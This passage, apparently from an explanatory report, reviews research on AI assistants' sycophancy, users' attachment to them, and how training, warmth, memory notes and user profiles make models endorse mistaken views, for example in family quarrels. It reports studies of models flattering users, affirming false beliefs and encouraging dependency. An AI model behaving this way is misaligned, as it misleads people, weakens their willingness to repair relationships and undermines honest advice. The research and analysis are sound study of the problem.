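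### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes **liking**, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from **wanting**, the drive to have it again. They usually occur together, but a person can have one without the other. A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes he stopped enjoying years ago.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. Their score then fell by 0.17 points per session while the relationship-avoiding versions' score rose by 0.19, which narrowed the gap to about 4 points after 19 more sessions. Participants never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

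Separation distress, which may be a fair measure of wanting, rose over the same weeks. The warmer versions also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points. They slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but after four weeks they had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

These are averages, and an average can hide people who moved in opposite directions. The researchers therefore estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant and sorted everyone into four groups:

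| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who came to want the AI more while liking it less show what the paper calls signals of dependency formation. This pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking versions, with one additional case for every 23 people who had one of them instead of a relationship-avoiding version.

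One extra case for every 23 people is about 43 extra cases per 1,000. The paper's odds ratio of 1.28 implies that roughly 210 people in 1,000 would show the pattern with a cold assistant and roughly 250 with a warm one, so most of the cases would have occurred anyway. The effect was larger for people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, which is the combination closest to how people use companion apps. Compared with people who had neither, there was one extra case for every 11 people, or about 91 per 1,000.

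"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The main analysis considers only the direction of each trend, so it counts anyone whose enjoyment fell and whose sadness rose, however slightly. The study also measured wanting by sadness at the end of the week, which is a sign of attachment rather than of being unable to cope without the AI. Much of that sadness appeared when the study was about to end. The study did not compare AI conversation with any other activity, so it is difficult to know how unusual the pattern is. De Freitas cites another trial in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion four weeks after the study.

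The trial did not test whether attached users are worse at resisting harmful validation. Participants did discuss moral dilemmas, a donation to charity and whether to stay in the study, and the team measured how much the AI influenced them, but it is keeping those results for a separate paper. Those results will mostly concern persuasion, where the AI argues for something, rather than validation, where it approves of what the user already wants to do. Raising λ also changes both the bond and the AI's replies, so to isolate the bond's effect, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same validating reply at the end.

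### Repeated conversations and memory

Google DeepMind's trial was closer to the situation of the woman and her sister because everyone in it asked for advice about relationships. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) covers 992 people who talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included personal boundaries, a past hurt and a difficult conversation they needed to have.

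The researchers tested whether it matters how much the chatbot knows about the user. One group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. A second group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. A third group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life, personality and values.

Closeness to the chatbot rose from session to session at about the same rate in all three groups. Neither memory nor the questionnaire made a detectable difference, even though both groups rated their chatbot as much more personalised than the control group did. Memory did little in Kirk and colleagues' trial either, though it moved people slightly towards seeing the AI as a friend. One reason may be that a warm manner already makes people feel remembered. Even among people whose AI had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions scored 13.2 points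 higher for seeming to remember.

This is some evidence against the earlier worry that a stored name and shared history make an assistant seem irreplaceable. But five days or four weeks of history is not much to lose, while the woman has five months, including the custody hearings. Nobody has run a trial that long comparing assistants with and without memory.

Participants also became more willing to accept and act on the chatbot's advice as the days went by. In the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to do so than the control group. The researchers think participants may have reacted against a chatbot that seemed to know too much too soon. That explanation fits the questionnaire group better than the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalise replies may have been enough to change how it came across.

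The study cannot show that people took more advice because they felt closer to the chatbot, and Akbulut and colleagues do not claim that it does. They make the same point about disclosure, which rose alongside closeness. Participants also rated the chatbot as more competent and useful every day, which would be a good reason to take its advice. The order of the topics may have contributed too, because the list begins with an abstract exercise (a blueprint for a healthy relationship) and ends with a conversation the participant actually has to have.

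After the last session, participants did a task meant to catch people relying on the AI too much. They had to give unusual uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. On average, they did accept about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027), but accepting those is not a mistake, and the difference may be chance because the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

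The result is mildly reassuring about memory, but it provides little evidence about attachment, since memory had not made anyone feel closer. It's also much easier to see that a saucepan can't do something than that a sister deserves another chance.

After the five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than they had before. The questionnaire group showed no drop for friends and experts. A second opinion is one of the main ways to notice that an assistant has endorsed a bad idea, so an assistant that makes people reluctant to seek one could do harm even if they remain as critical as ever of what it tells them. However, the study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so repeated questions about advice may have changed people's answers.

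### Who becomes attached

In both trials the researchers chose what people talked to, but outside a trial people choose for themselves. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. These participants tended to be younger and to use AI heavily in general.

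The most detailed data on committed users come from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them also donated chat histories. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with their favourite chatbot. Asking people why they use a chatbot can therefore miss many who have some kind of bond with it.

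People with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, and more willing to confide in one. Non-binary users were also more likely to name companionship. Single people were slightly less likely to, which does not fit the idea that chatbots replace a missing partner. Together with age and length of use, these characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in who came for companionship, so a developer could not use them to predict which users will become attached.

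Companionship also differs slightly from attachment. The survey's closest measure of attachment is probably its intensity-of-use scale, which includes questions about emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent with them. Intensity had no detectable link with the size of people's social networks. It was higher among people who had used the platform for longer, perhaps because bonds grow with use or because people without a bond leave.

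People who used chatbots more intensely tended to have higher well-being, while those who used them mainly for companionship tended to have lower well-being, especially if they used them intensely or confided in them a lot. Stanford University (2026) calls the result for confiding especially striking, because opening up to other people tends to go with feeling better. But Zhang and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and unhappy people may have more to confide. In the donated chats where users disclosed a great deal, emotional distress was the most common subject, and 18.0% of those chats touched on suicidal thoughts.

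*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey by Liu and colleagues that measured attachment itself. More frequent users of AI companions were more attached, and more attached users reported higher well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. If the link between attachment and a less clear sense of self holds up, it could matter for harmful validation, because people who are unsure of themselves may give more weight to an assistant's opinion of them. That is speculation, and the survey doesn't show whether the attachment or the unclear sense of self came first.

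*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship later, and those who did so tended to become lonelier. The researchers urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. In a separate analysis, more chatbot use did not lead to a weaker sense of social connection.

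How people relate to other humans may also play a part. Attachment anxiety is a lasting worry about rejection, which *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* measures with statements such as "I often worry that other people do not really love me". In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, users whose AI companion met more of their psychological needs were more likely to depend on it in a problematic way, and this link was stronger among people with high attachment anxiety. The difference was not large, and the evidence again comes from associations rather than an experiment.

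Someone who fears rejection might well find it harder to dismiss approval, whether it comes from a person or a machine. To separate this tendency from any effect of the bond with the assistant, researchers would need to measure loneliness and attachment anxiety before people first open the app. A single survey of existing users, such as the Character.AI survey, cannot do this.

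## How building a bond changes what the assistant says

Kirk and colleagues built their steering vector to make a model seek a relationship with its user, but the vector also raised the model's sycophancy score. If other ways of building a bond also raise sycophancy, attached users receive more endorsement (V in the equation for J). Almost all the evidence on this comes from tests of models, which measure what assistants say but not whether users believe it.

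### How ratings come to reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it can continue a conversation in almost any tone. Developers then train it to give replies that people prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps.

Raters first compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply that raters picked. The assistant then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty stops the assistant from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

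None of these steps asks for flattery. But if raters pick the more agreeable reply slightly more often, agreement earns a slightly higher score, and the last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the usual mathematical treatment,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β)

Here Δ is how much higher an agreeing reply scores, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55 times out of 100. The standard reward model then gives Δ = ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 55% of the time afterwards if β is 1, but 88% of the time if β is 0.1. These numbers are invented, and real replies differ in much more than agreement. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal proof by Shapira and colleagues that this kind of training amplifies sycophancy because endorsing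 users' beliefs is linked to earning reward.

Raters seem to favour agreement only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study for Meta, examined three public collections of human ratings. In the collection with the largest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Often the user was right, so agreeing was the correct answer.

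One worrying exception was that voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. Annotators whom another project recruited from five countries to capture diverse values leaned very slightly the other way (−2.3 points), so it matters a good deal who does the rating. Like the Arena voters, ordinary participants in an experiment by Cheng (2025) rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality.

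Developers also have language models rate replies against written criteria, which can favour agreement without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". For each of 20 such values, the team then trained a small model twice, once with criteria emphasising the value and once with criteria emphasising its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time under the first kind of criteria and 36.9% under the second. For supportiveness, the difference was 6 points.

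These effects are small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. However, the gap was still widening when training ended.

### The GPT-4o update and the protests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and the company withdrew it within days.

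The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, according to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*. Such ratings can be riskier than those of hired raters, because users may be rating advice about their own quarrels. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also thought that the combination of changes to memory and other features may have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

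Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trial comparisons liked it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that these favourable evaluations persuaded OpenAI to launch it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time users protested the removal. Some said they had lost a friend or a partner, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. When it removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, users protested again.

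OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before the protests, but Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4o's replies were still clearly more sycophantic than those of its replacement, GPT-5. The protesters were therefore asking for a more sycophantic assistant, though they may simply have missed GPT-4o's style or known how to get good work out of it.

The episode shows how attachment can influence what an assistant says to everyone. A developer that makes its model less agreeable may lose the subscribers who are fondest of the old one, and who have a strong reason to complain publicly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability to being discontinued as a potentially harmful trait of companions, and commercial incentives as a cause of such traits. Measuring long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem, because someone who has spent a year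 with an assistant could well be satisfied with it because it takes her side.

### Training models to be warm

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it whether warmth alone makes a model agree more. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested this by retraining five models, from a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

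The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and factual content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies. The retrained models sounded warmer, according to both an automatic measure and human raters.

Next, the researchers gave the original and the warm models questions with known answers. These covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the test. Warmth training added 8.6 points to the error rate in medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. On average it added 7.43 points, a relative increase of about 60%. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.)

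The team then gave each question an extra sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude toward the model or a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry he feels down and tells him he is right.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
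|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Only some of these errors are sycophancy. In the comparison that included false beliefs, the warm models made 6.8 points more errors even on plain questions, where the user had offered no opinion to agree with, so the false belief accounts for roughly 4 of the 11 points. Still, people who ask for advice while upset and already hold a mistaken view are in the worst position, and many people who confide in an assistant fit that description.

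The warm models made more errors with everyone, but messages that expressed closeness to the model did not significantly widen the gap. This is reassuring for attached users, although a single added sentence is a poor substitute for attachment formed over months of conversation.

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

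For the most important check, the team retrained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had covered only two. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Retraining on these conversations therefore did little harm by itself, and the effect depended on the tone of the replies.

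Simply instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects, though one model's error rates still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute the declines to the retraining data instead. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more, though it should have done none if warmth were the problem. One model lost 14 points in mathematics and 9 in truthfulness after training on the original replies, whereas with the warm replies it gained 2 points in mathematics and lost the same 9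 in truthfulness.

The two groups used different controls, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues used cold replies, whose concise, direct style might have helped the models on factual questions and offset some damage from the retraining. Shi and colleagues left the replies unchanged, which is a cleaner control for tone. But they used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, and the smallest model in the *Nature* paper was the only one there whose general knowledge suffered. Shi and colleagues' objection probably explains some of the loss in small models, but it does not easily explain why larger models did worse with warm replies than with cold ones.

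In Shi and colleagues' test, the three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 94% to 96% of the time before any retraining. Training on warm replies could hardly have raised that rate, so the lack of a difference between warm and neutral training is weak evidence that warmth doesn't increase sycophancy.

Their results on emotion also differ from those in *Nature*. When they surrounded questions with expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation, the models resisted sycophancy more often, but usually by no more than 3 percentage points. Whether a user's distress makes an assistant more agreeable may therefore depend on the model and on how the test phrases the distress.

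### Memory and profiles

Shared memories are another way to build a bond, and they affect replies even when the assistant's tone stays the same. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories about everyday conflicts, adapted from an online forum where readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong.

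Each model answered without any context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile that a program had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history, in points | Change with profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
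| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the models, a short profile increased agreeableness far more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may have mattered more than the information about the students. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so length alone may be part of the problem in that model.

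The students mostly discussed coursework and practical matters, and the stories were not about their own lives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger but more artificial test of 14 models, using 3,298 messages from invented people. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the sender just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, while a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when that conversation was with a different invented person.

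So in most models, agreement seems to increase because of the personal content and not just the amount of text. When a long conversation separated the profile from the question, the profile's effect shrank. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) shows how memory can do this. Commercial memory systems usually extract a few short notes from a conversation, rather than keeping all of it, and insert those notes into later conversations. In the experiment, a simulated user expressed a mistaken view in a short conversation with an assistant. A model later answered a question about the same matter, given either the full conversation or only the notes.

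On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it had the full conversation. With notes from a system called Mem0, it switched in 41.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The rise was much smaller on scientific and medical questions, from 1.1% to 3.5% for GPT-5.2.

The notes tended to record what the user believed but not how the assistant had replied. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism, because the notes then included the user's change of mind.

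In the invented case, the assistant might once have told the woman that her sister could have had a reason for what she did. If the woman didn't accept this, the system may store only that her sister betrays confidences. When the assistant reads its notes months later, it would find the grievance but not its own objection.

This problem looks fixable. Bensal and colleagues changed Mem0 so that it also processed the assistant's side of the conversation, and sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a short summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8% without hurting the model's factual recall. A warning that the notes might contain misconceptions helped less (26.5%). The modified Mem0 often records the assistant's objections as if they were the user's own views. The summary method has no way to resolve contradictions, so the summaries would probably get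 worse over months of use.

In the trials described earlier, memory did little to make people feel closer to an assistant. It could still make the assistant agree with people more, including those who feel no attachment to it.

### Where sycophancy occurs in real conversations

Most of these tests use invented messages, but Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses real ones. The company took a random sample of a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier assessed whether Claude was sycophantic, for instance by giving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

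Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only one side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The woman's question about her sister belongs in the relationship category.

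Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users objected to something it had said, compared with 9% of those in which they did not. Users also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in others (15%), which Anthropic suggests helps explain the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations.

Pushback can explain only a little of the high sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships. If users push back in 21% of these conversations, and the sycophancy rate is 18% with pushback and 9% without it, the overall rate would be 0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9, or about 11%, which is well below 25%. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect when people talk about relationships, something else about these conversations must matter more. One-sided accounts are an obvious candidate, since the person being described isn't there to object.

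The study did not measure attachment, so it cannot show whether Claude agreed more with users who were fond of it. The classifier was a version of Claude and may have missed sycophancy that a human reader would notice.

### Whether warmth has to bring agreement

Warmth and agreement are likely to come together because language models learn from human writing, and people who want to preserve a relationship soften unpleasant truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns to write like a friend may therefore learn to go along with people as friends do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. Another is that raters reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. The results support a link between warmth and agreement, since the models learned to affirm false beliefs even though the rewritten replies used to train them were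 supposed to keep the facts unchanged.

But an assistant can be consistently friendly without always agreeing, since it can validate a feeling without endorsing a plan. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the reply moves towards that cue, and the result is a loss of what the paper calls epistemic integrity, such as a missing correction. Acknowledging a feeling can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third.

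The *Nature* experiment's definition of warmth also partly built in the result, because the warm replies included "validating language" as well as empathy and informal language. People often combine these in conversation, but developers don't have to. The experiment cannot show whether an empathetic model without the validating language would have made the same mistakes.

Some models that developers intend to be friendly do not seem to agree much more when they know the user. Ibrahim and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that aim for a "warm relationship" with users, yet giving Claude 4.6 Opus a user profile barely changed how often it agreed inappropriately. That test did not measure how warm its replies were. On balance, warmth probably makes a model more agreeable by default, but developers can prevent much of this by training against it.

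The simplest remedy is to tell a model not to be sycophantic. This sometimes works, but *SWAY* (2026) found that the effect varied widely and could make the problem worse. Asking models to reason about how they would answer if the user had taken a different position worked better and brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them. However, Claude Haiku already leaned slightly against its users, and this method pushed it much further in that direction, which is a problem because reflexive disagreement would be no more useful to the woman than constant agreement.

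Dubois and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, changed the user's message instead. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two of these models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

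Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements had sycophancy scores 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose further when the user sounded more certain, for example by writing "I am convinced that" instead of making a plain claim. They were also higher for statements in the first person than for the same statements about "the user". Replies about hobbies and relationships were more sycophantic than replies about medicine and mental health.

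As a remedy, the team therefore had a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering it. Replies were scored on the scale of the team's statistical analysis, where lower means less sycophantic. They scored 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 when the model was told not to be sycophantic. They scored 0.16 when the answering model rewrote the statement, and −0.55 when a separate model rewrote it and passed on only the question.

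Users can rewrite their own statements as questions. Instead of writing that her sister is toxic and has to go, the woman could ask whether someone should cut off a sister over three broken confidences. But part of the effect may come from the grading, since a question contains no opinion and so leaves less to agree with. The test used topics without a clear right answer, so it can't show that the replies became more accurate. Rewriting may also remove the feeling from a message, and an attached user might not welcome a reply that ignores that feeling.

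Training takes more resources but can be more selective. Shi and colleagues trained some models to be uniformly warm and others on 4,803 examples with a tone suited to each task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm for messages that invited sycophancy. In one model, the varied-tone training raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, the largest improvement from any of their training, but about 90% of answers were still sycophantic. The uniformly warm models scored highest for empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons, so varying the tone meant losing some warmth.

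Anthropic's retraining seems to have worked better, though on far more capable models. The company identified how people push back in conversations about relationships, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. It wrote artificial conversations that followed these patterns, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. The results of such training depend on the grading criteria, as Meta's experiment with supportiveness shows, and Anthropic's criteria favoured candour.

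Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Each new model received the earlier exchange as if it had written the replies, which makes it harder to depart from them. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. The two models differed in many other ways, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

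In one conversation, a person asked whether some text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It used what the person had confided as a reason to disagree, so a long shared history does not have to make an assistant more agreeable.

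## How validation sways people who have no attachment

Suppose the assistant tells the woman that she is right to cut her sister off, rather than using what she has confided to disagree with her. How much more confident that should make her depends on how likely the assistant would have been to agree if she were wrong.

### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

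odds of being right after agreement = odds before × P(agrees if she is right) / P(agrees if she is wrong)

Her odds are the chance that she is right divided by the chance that she is wrong. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance of being right, or odds of 1, and asks a candid adviser who agrees with 90% of people who are right and 30% of people who are wrong. If he agrees with her, her odds are multiplied by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and her chance of being right rises to 75%. A flatterer might agree with 95% of people who are right and 90% of people who are wrong. His agreement multiplies her odds by only 1.06, which raises her chance to 51%.

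The error grows with repetition. If she asks on three evenings, mistakes the flatterer for a candid adviser and treats his replies as independent, her odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or a probability of 96%. The replies justify only 54%, and even that is too high, because three replies based on the same one-sided story are hardly independent.

A flatterer's disagreement is more informative than his agreement. He disagrees with 5% of people who are right and 10% of people who are wrong, so his disagreement halves the odds that a person is right, lowering a 50% chance to 33%.

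Attachment would matter here if it made users assume the assistant was more candid. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be candid or a flatterer. A yes should then raise her confidence from 50% to 61%. If five months of conversations have convinced the woman that her assistant is 80% likely to be candid, the same yes should raise hers from 50% to 68%. The attached user would gain 18 points and the new user 11, so d in the equation for J would be 7. If the five months had instead taught the woman to discount the assistant's approval, d would be negative.

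### Why careful reasoning is not enough

People do not usually reason by Bayes' rule, but even those who did could go wrong. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who follows the rule perfectly. She wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts by giving it a 50% chance. In each round she voices an opinion, and the surer she is of one side, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one sometimes gives whatever reply best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if that reply is false.

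This chatbot does not steer her toward any particular opinion, but each supportive reply makes her a little surer of her own, so she is more likely to voice it again in the next round and receive more support. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that flattered her in every round. Even flattery in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly.

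The team then tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped, but it could still choose the truths that suited the user. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, because she could estimate from its replies how far to trust it. But when the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds, she still became falsely certain more often than with an impartial one. Above 50%, she could easily detect the flattery. Selective truths were harder for her to detect than made-up claims.

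The simulated user has no feelings about the chatbot, so a spiral of this kind does not require attachment. The researchers chose the model's settings rather than measuring them in real users, so the model shows that a spiral can happen but not how often it does. The informed user starts out unsure how sycophantic the chatbot is. An attached user who starts out convinced of its honesty would probably do worse, though the researchers did not simulate one.

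Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants had to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel that the guess was confirmed, even though the set also fits the true rule.

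After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied another set. When the sets came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose sets. The ordinary chatbot also inflated participants' confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random group, which may have raised its success rate somewhat.

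A chatbot instructed to praise its users did no worse than the ordinary one (11.8%), so the choice of examples may have mattered more than flattery. An assistant could mislead the woman in the same way by answering her doubts with three more signs that her sister is untrustworthy, all taken from her own account.

### Advice about real quarrels

The experiments closest to the woman's family conflict are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what people had done or planned to do. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and seven were open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

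The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. They also judged 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong and been told they were, and sided with the writer in 51% of them. In a third set of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when one had sent some documents, the models endorsed 47% of the acts.

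The article's best-known figure is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which means 49 percentage points. In the advice requests, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time and the models did so 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 points, according to the appendix of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The models therefore endorsed people more than twice as often.

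Those rates include only answers that took a clear side. An automatic judge excluded 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's answers as neutral or only implicitly approving. Explicit endorsements make up about 12% of all human answers and 25% of all answers from the average model. The average model's rate is still about twice the human rate, but the gap is only 13 percentage points, and two of the 11 models had rates close to the human one.

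The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be wrong. In one, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done.

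In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers looked for people who had experienced something very similar to one of four common situations, such as leaving someone out of a party or interfering in a friend's love life. Each person then had eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o. Its instructions were to view the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to be polite and empathic in both cases. On seven-point scales (eight-point for trust), people who had the approving version differed from the others as follows:

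| What participants rated | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.45 | +9% |
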